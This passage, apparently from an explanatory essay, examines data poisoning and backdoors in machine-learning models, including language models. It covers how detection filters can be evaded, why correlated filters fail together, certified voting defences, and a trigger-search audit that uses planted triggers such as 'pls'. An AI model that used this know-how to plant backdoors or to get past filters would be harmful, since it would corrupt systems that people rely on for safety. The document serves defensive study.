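In the joint study by Anthropic and two British institutes, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. This filter would probably stop an attacker who supplied 1,000 documents and almost certainly fail against one who supplied 3,000. The chance that it fails against a given attack is close to zero or close to one, depending on how many documents the attacker supplies.

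The attacker also chooses the kind of poison. A filter might catch 999 of 1,000 kinds of attack every time and always miss the last. Its average miss rate would be 0.1% if all the kinds were equally common, but an attacker who found the last kind would get past the filter every time. A safety case needs the miss rate for the worst realistic attack, which can be far higher than a benchmark average.

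HSE separates random failures, such as worn-out parts, from systematic ones, such as design errors. Spare parts and regular tests protect against random failures. Systematic failures call for careful management of the system from design to modification, and for protective systems that do not share the same weakness. Poisoning is closer to a systematic failure because every copy of a poisoned model has the same fault, whereas when a valve sticks, the identical valve next to it usually still works.

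A training monitor is also limited by the person who has to respond to its alarm. HSE typically assumes that plant operators fail to take the right action one time in ten, or at best one time in 100 with exceptional care over their training and the alarm's design. Even a perfect monitor would therefore give at most SIL 1 protection if engineers did no better than a typical operator. They might well do worse after hundreds of harmless loss spikes, like those in the largest K2-Horizon run. HSE also recommends a clear written response for each safety alarm, which would be hard to write for a loss spike because it could have many causes.

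### How many tests a low miss rate takes

Even if attackers chose their methods at random, demonstrating a low miss rate would take many tests. If a filter misses a share $p$ of attacks, it catches $n$ independent attacks in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

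The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. This gives the number of tests, all without a miss, that a tester needs for each level:

| To show a miss rate below | Tests needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (SIL 1) | 29 |
| 1 in 100 (SIL 2) | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 (SIL 3) | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 (SIL 4) | 29,956 |

A single miss raises the number of tests needed to show a miss rate below one in 1,000 to about 4,700.

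GradSentry, the gradient filter for fine-tuning data, caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of data set and attack. If each combination counts as one test, the true miss rate could be as high as 17%, which would be too high even for SIL 1.

Counting samples instead of attacks gives a much larger $n$, but the samples are not independent. A detector that catches 3,000 pictures altered by one program has passed closer to one test than to 3,000. If the pictures came from ten programs, chosen at random from all those an attacker might use, the detector could still miss up to 26% of programs. The bound also covers only the kinds of attack that the tester sampled, so tests on public tools, however many, don't give a miss rate for a private one.

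Full tests also take a lot of compute, because the tester has to train a model on the filtered data each time to find out whether the attack worked. Three thousand such runs are feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

Software engineers faced this problem before data poisoning was a concern. *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history from the consultancy Adelard, recounts that researchers at NASA and elsewhere studied the limits of testing around 1993. It puts the practical limit of testing at about one failure in 10,000, and adds that this figure left out doubts about the assumptions behind the tests. With poisoning, the main assumption is that future attacks will resemble past ones, and attackers have good reason to make theirs different.

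### Two filters that miss the same poison

If two filters each miss 10% of poisoned samples, together they miss 1% ($0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$) only if their misses are independent. If both filters miss the same samples, the pair still misses 10%.

Safety engineers have the same difficulty with pairs of sensors that can fail together, for example in a power cut. Calculations under IEC 61508 therefore include a common-cause fraction, $\beta$, as The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations Easy or Difficult* (2023) sets out. If $q$ is the chance that one filter misses a sample, the chance that both miss it is roughly

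$$\beta q + \bigl[(1-\beta)\,q\bigr]^2$$

For two filters that each miss 10%:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by both, out of 10,000 poisoned samples |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 181 |
| 50% | 525 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Even if only 10% of each filter's misses have a common cause, nearly twice as many poisoned samples get through as would if the filters failed independently. The real share may well be higher. For example, two filters that check for mismatched captions would both pass a Nightshade picture, because its caption is correct.

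An attacker who has copies of both filters can do better still by making many samples and publishing only those that pass both, so neither filter would catch any of the published samples. If the filters are independent and 1% of samples pass both, the attacker needs about 30,000 candidates to get 300. At the speed reported for Nightshade, making them would take 33 days on one graphics card.

To prevent one fault from disabling several safeguards, HSE recommends using different technologies and keeping them physically and organisationally separate. For training data, this could mean combining a filter with a limit on how much each supplier may contribute and a check on the finished model's output. These safeguards could still fail together if, for example, the output check uses a knowledge graph compiled from PubMed, because a false article in PubMed could pass as trusted training data and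 also corrupt the graph.

### Guarantees from voting

Certified defences avoid the need to sample attacks. They offer a proof that no poison of any kind can change a given answer, as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of samples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the most influential design:

1. Assign every training sample to one of $k$ parts, using a number calculated from the sample alone. For images, they added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by $k$.
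2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all $k$ models and return the answer with the most votes.

Adding a poisoned sample cannot move any other sample to a different part, so it affects one model and therefore one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then ignoring ties, the attacker can add or remove this many samples without changing the result:

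$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 35 of 50 models classify a sign as "stop" and 12 classify it as "speed limit". The gap is 23, so $\rho = 11$. If 11 models switch from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" still leads by 24 to 23, but a twelfth switch would reverse the result. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another.

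The company can calculate this without clean data. If up to 11 of its samples are poisoned, the models would have given the same answer without them. The answer could still be wrong, but the proof shows that those samples would not be the cause.

More models allow a bigger gap, up to a guarantee of half their number, but each of them has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the number of added or removed samples at which half the test images still had a correct and guaranteed answer:

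| Data | Models | Samples tolerated | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

The guarantee is useful for simple digits but small for photographs. Nine images are 0.018% of CIFAR-10, while the backdoor attacks described earlier used at least 50. Accuracy also fell to 70%, whereas an ordinary network gets well over 90%. The guarantee figures are medians, so an attacker could aim at an input with a smaller gap.

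The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn from all the images but use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the method tolerated 392 wrong labels at 89% accuracy. This could suit a company that takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them.

Training takes little more computation than usual, because each model sees only a small part of the data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total to train. Using them takes more computation than using a single model, because every input has to go through all of them.

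Later work has improved the method gradually. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) raised the share of test images with a guarantee by at most 3 to 5 percentage points. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) estimates how many models a data set can support by dividing its size by the number of samples one model needs. If a usable model needs 1,000 images, for example, a set of 50,000 supports 50 models and a guarantee against at most 25 poisoned samples.

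The proof also assumes that one poisoned sample can completely control its model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand. In certain cases, this gave 10 models a stronger guarantee than 1,000 had without it. The method covers only label changes, and its exact result for neural networks applies to infinitely wide networks, which are a mathematical idealisation.

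Other certificates do not need voting. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes a way to bound all the parameter values that ordinary training could reach if an attacker changed a limited number of samples. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one sample, also gives some provable protection. The same paper says research on poisoning certificates is much less developed than research on attacks against finished models.

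### Guarantees for generated text

Voting is harder to apply to a generative model than to a classifier. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but a language model can write the same advice in thousands of ways, so its copies may rarely agree on a whole sentence. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so changing one early vote can change everything that follows. The problem is even worse for image generators, because two models almost never produce exactly the same picture.

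*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that poison cannot change the generated text at all. Validity, which is often enough for safety, means that poison cannot produce a particular harmful text, such as an instruction to mix bleach with ammonia.

Keeping a harmful token out is also easier to guarantee than keeping the output unchanged. Suppose 15 models vote on the next token, with 8 votes for A, 6 for B and 1 for a harmful token, C. An attacker can replace A with B by moving two votes from A to B. To make C win, the attacker has to move five votes to it, taking some from both A and B.

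In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and trained a small set of added parameters on each. To make the models choose a different valid tool for the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is close to the maximum possible with 500 models.

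The system chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. A company could therefore have a strong guarantee that poison did not cause an answer, but the answer could still be wrong. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics card took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them at the same time would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

The guarantees were weaker for a chatbot trained on human preferences, partly because the test used only 20 models. Under the basic voting method, an average of about six tokens were guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker changed one example, and one or fewer if the attacker changed nine. The validity guarantee covered more tokens, 20 to 25 with one changed example and 8 to 9 with nine.

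Voting worked better against a real attack than the proofs guarantee. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack's highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting reduced it to 5.7%. Voting lowered the success rate in all 24 comparisons.

The models in each voting group started from the same pre-trained model, and the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor in that pre-trained model could control every vote, which is the kind of common-cause failure HSE warns about. Each certificate also applies to only one prompt, so a safe result for an ordinary question does not cover the same question with a trigger added.

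A certified defence's guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples look like, but only if there are no more than a set number of them. A company has to enforce that limit by other means. If it knew who wrote each example and accepted at most 20 from each contributor, a guarantee against 240 changes would cover 12 contributors acting together. A cap on examples per account would not enforce the limit if one person could open thousands of accounts.

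### What authorities require and advise

The EU's AI Act sets the most direct legal duties. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to manage the quality and origin of their training data. Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but does not specify a detection rate. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

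Most official guidance is voluntary. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes attacks and defences but sets no minimum standard for defences. Guidance published in 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends tracking where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. The European standards body ETSI includes records of public training data among its baseline security requirements for AI. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses how AI can fit into functional safety. None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate for poisoned data.

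*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), advises companies and authorities to carry out their own risk analysis before they adopt a generative model. It warns that risks may remain even after an organisation has taken every countermeasure, and that removing some risks would limit what the model can do. It also notes that many risks can be addressed only during development, which leaves companies that buy a finished model dependent on the supplier.

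A required detection rate would mean little unless the regulator also specified which attacks it covered, and attackers could then use others. But without a required rate, a company can meet a duty to take appropriate measures and still be unable to give safety engineers the failure rate they need.

### Signatures, records and rollback

Several ordinary controls can support a filter without recognising poison. For example, a supplier can sign each file with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. This is stronger than a hash stored next to the data, because an intruder who can alter the file can often replace the hash too. But like a hash, a signature cannot reveal data that were already poisoned when the supplier signed them.

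A provenance record lists where each sample came from, when it arrived and what programs processed it. It may not stop an attack, but it reduces the work of recovering from one. If a company discovers that one supplier sold it altered images, it can identify every model trained on them and retrain those models without that supplier's data.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model works only if the company has kept a version from before the poisoning began and knows when it began. A plant that retrains its detector every week and keeps the last four versions cannot use rollback to undo poisoning that began two months ago.

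Further training on clean data is cheaper but unreliable. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes one backdoor, triggered by headlines about future events, that clean fine-tuning removed completely. It also cites attacks that survived such training, some of them unintentionally, because the model had learned the poison so strongly.

### Finding a trigger after the training data are gone

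A company that downloads a model may have no training data to filter and no clean version to compare it with. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor in this position could find a backdoor. The auditor has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger or whether there is one.

The group fine-tuned backdoors into roughly 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. One common trigger was the word "pls". Others were a phrase giving the year, a group of related names, a writing style or a mention of a particular person.

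The simplest method worked best. The group took about 24,000 random tokens, added each in turn to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Gradient-based searches never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are other strings that make a model misbehave and which also exist in unpoisoned models.

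The group had put the real trigger in the list of candidates, so this result shows only that an auditor can recognise a trigger after trying it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never think to try it. The search took about 3.6 million prompts per model, and trying every pair of the same 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion prompts. No list of tokens would reveal a backdoor that depends on the topic.

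A high score also does not always identify the real trigger. In one model, 97% of the random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe, so ranking first was not evidence that a candidate was the trigger. In another case, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring how strongly the model's parameters affect the behaviour when a candidate is present. Real triggers usually lowered this measure by at least 20%, while most jailbreaks did not.

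Ordinary tests were sometimes useful for spotting attacks. Average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, moved by up to 10%. TruthfulQA scores fell after attacks that disabled refusals and rose after attacks that made the model negative. But an auditor without a clean version of the model would have trouble knowing what the score should have been.

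### Protection that does not depend on the model

The audit, like the filters, leaves an unknown chance that a poisoned model goes into use. HSE's general advice for hazardous plants suggests a way to design for this. HSE prefers simple protective measures to complex ones and recommends using different kinds of technology, such as a pressure relief valve alongside an electronic system, so that one fault does not disable both.

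In a water plant, an independent safeguard could be a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the tank is full and has no connection to the network or the attack detector. If a poisoned detector allowed one attempted overflow every 10 years and the switch failed one time in 100, the tank would overflow about once in 1,000 years. Engineers can test the switch regularly and estimate its failure rate from experience, but they must also protect it from attackers with physical access.

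The company could still use a filter to make attempted overflows less frequent, but its safety case would not need a failure rate for the filter. The safety case would need a cautious estimate of how often attacks happen. That is also uncertain, but the company can use a range of estimates to work out how reliable the switch has to be. If attempts came once a year instead of once in 10 years, the same target would require a switch that fails at most one time in 1,000.

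Many medical uses have no equivalent of a float switch. An infusion pump can have a fixed dose limit, but no simple device can check free-form advice about a rare disease. The remaining protection is often a clinician who reads the answer. If clinicians were no more reliable than HSE's typical plant operator, they would miss one dangerous answer in ten.
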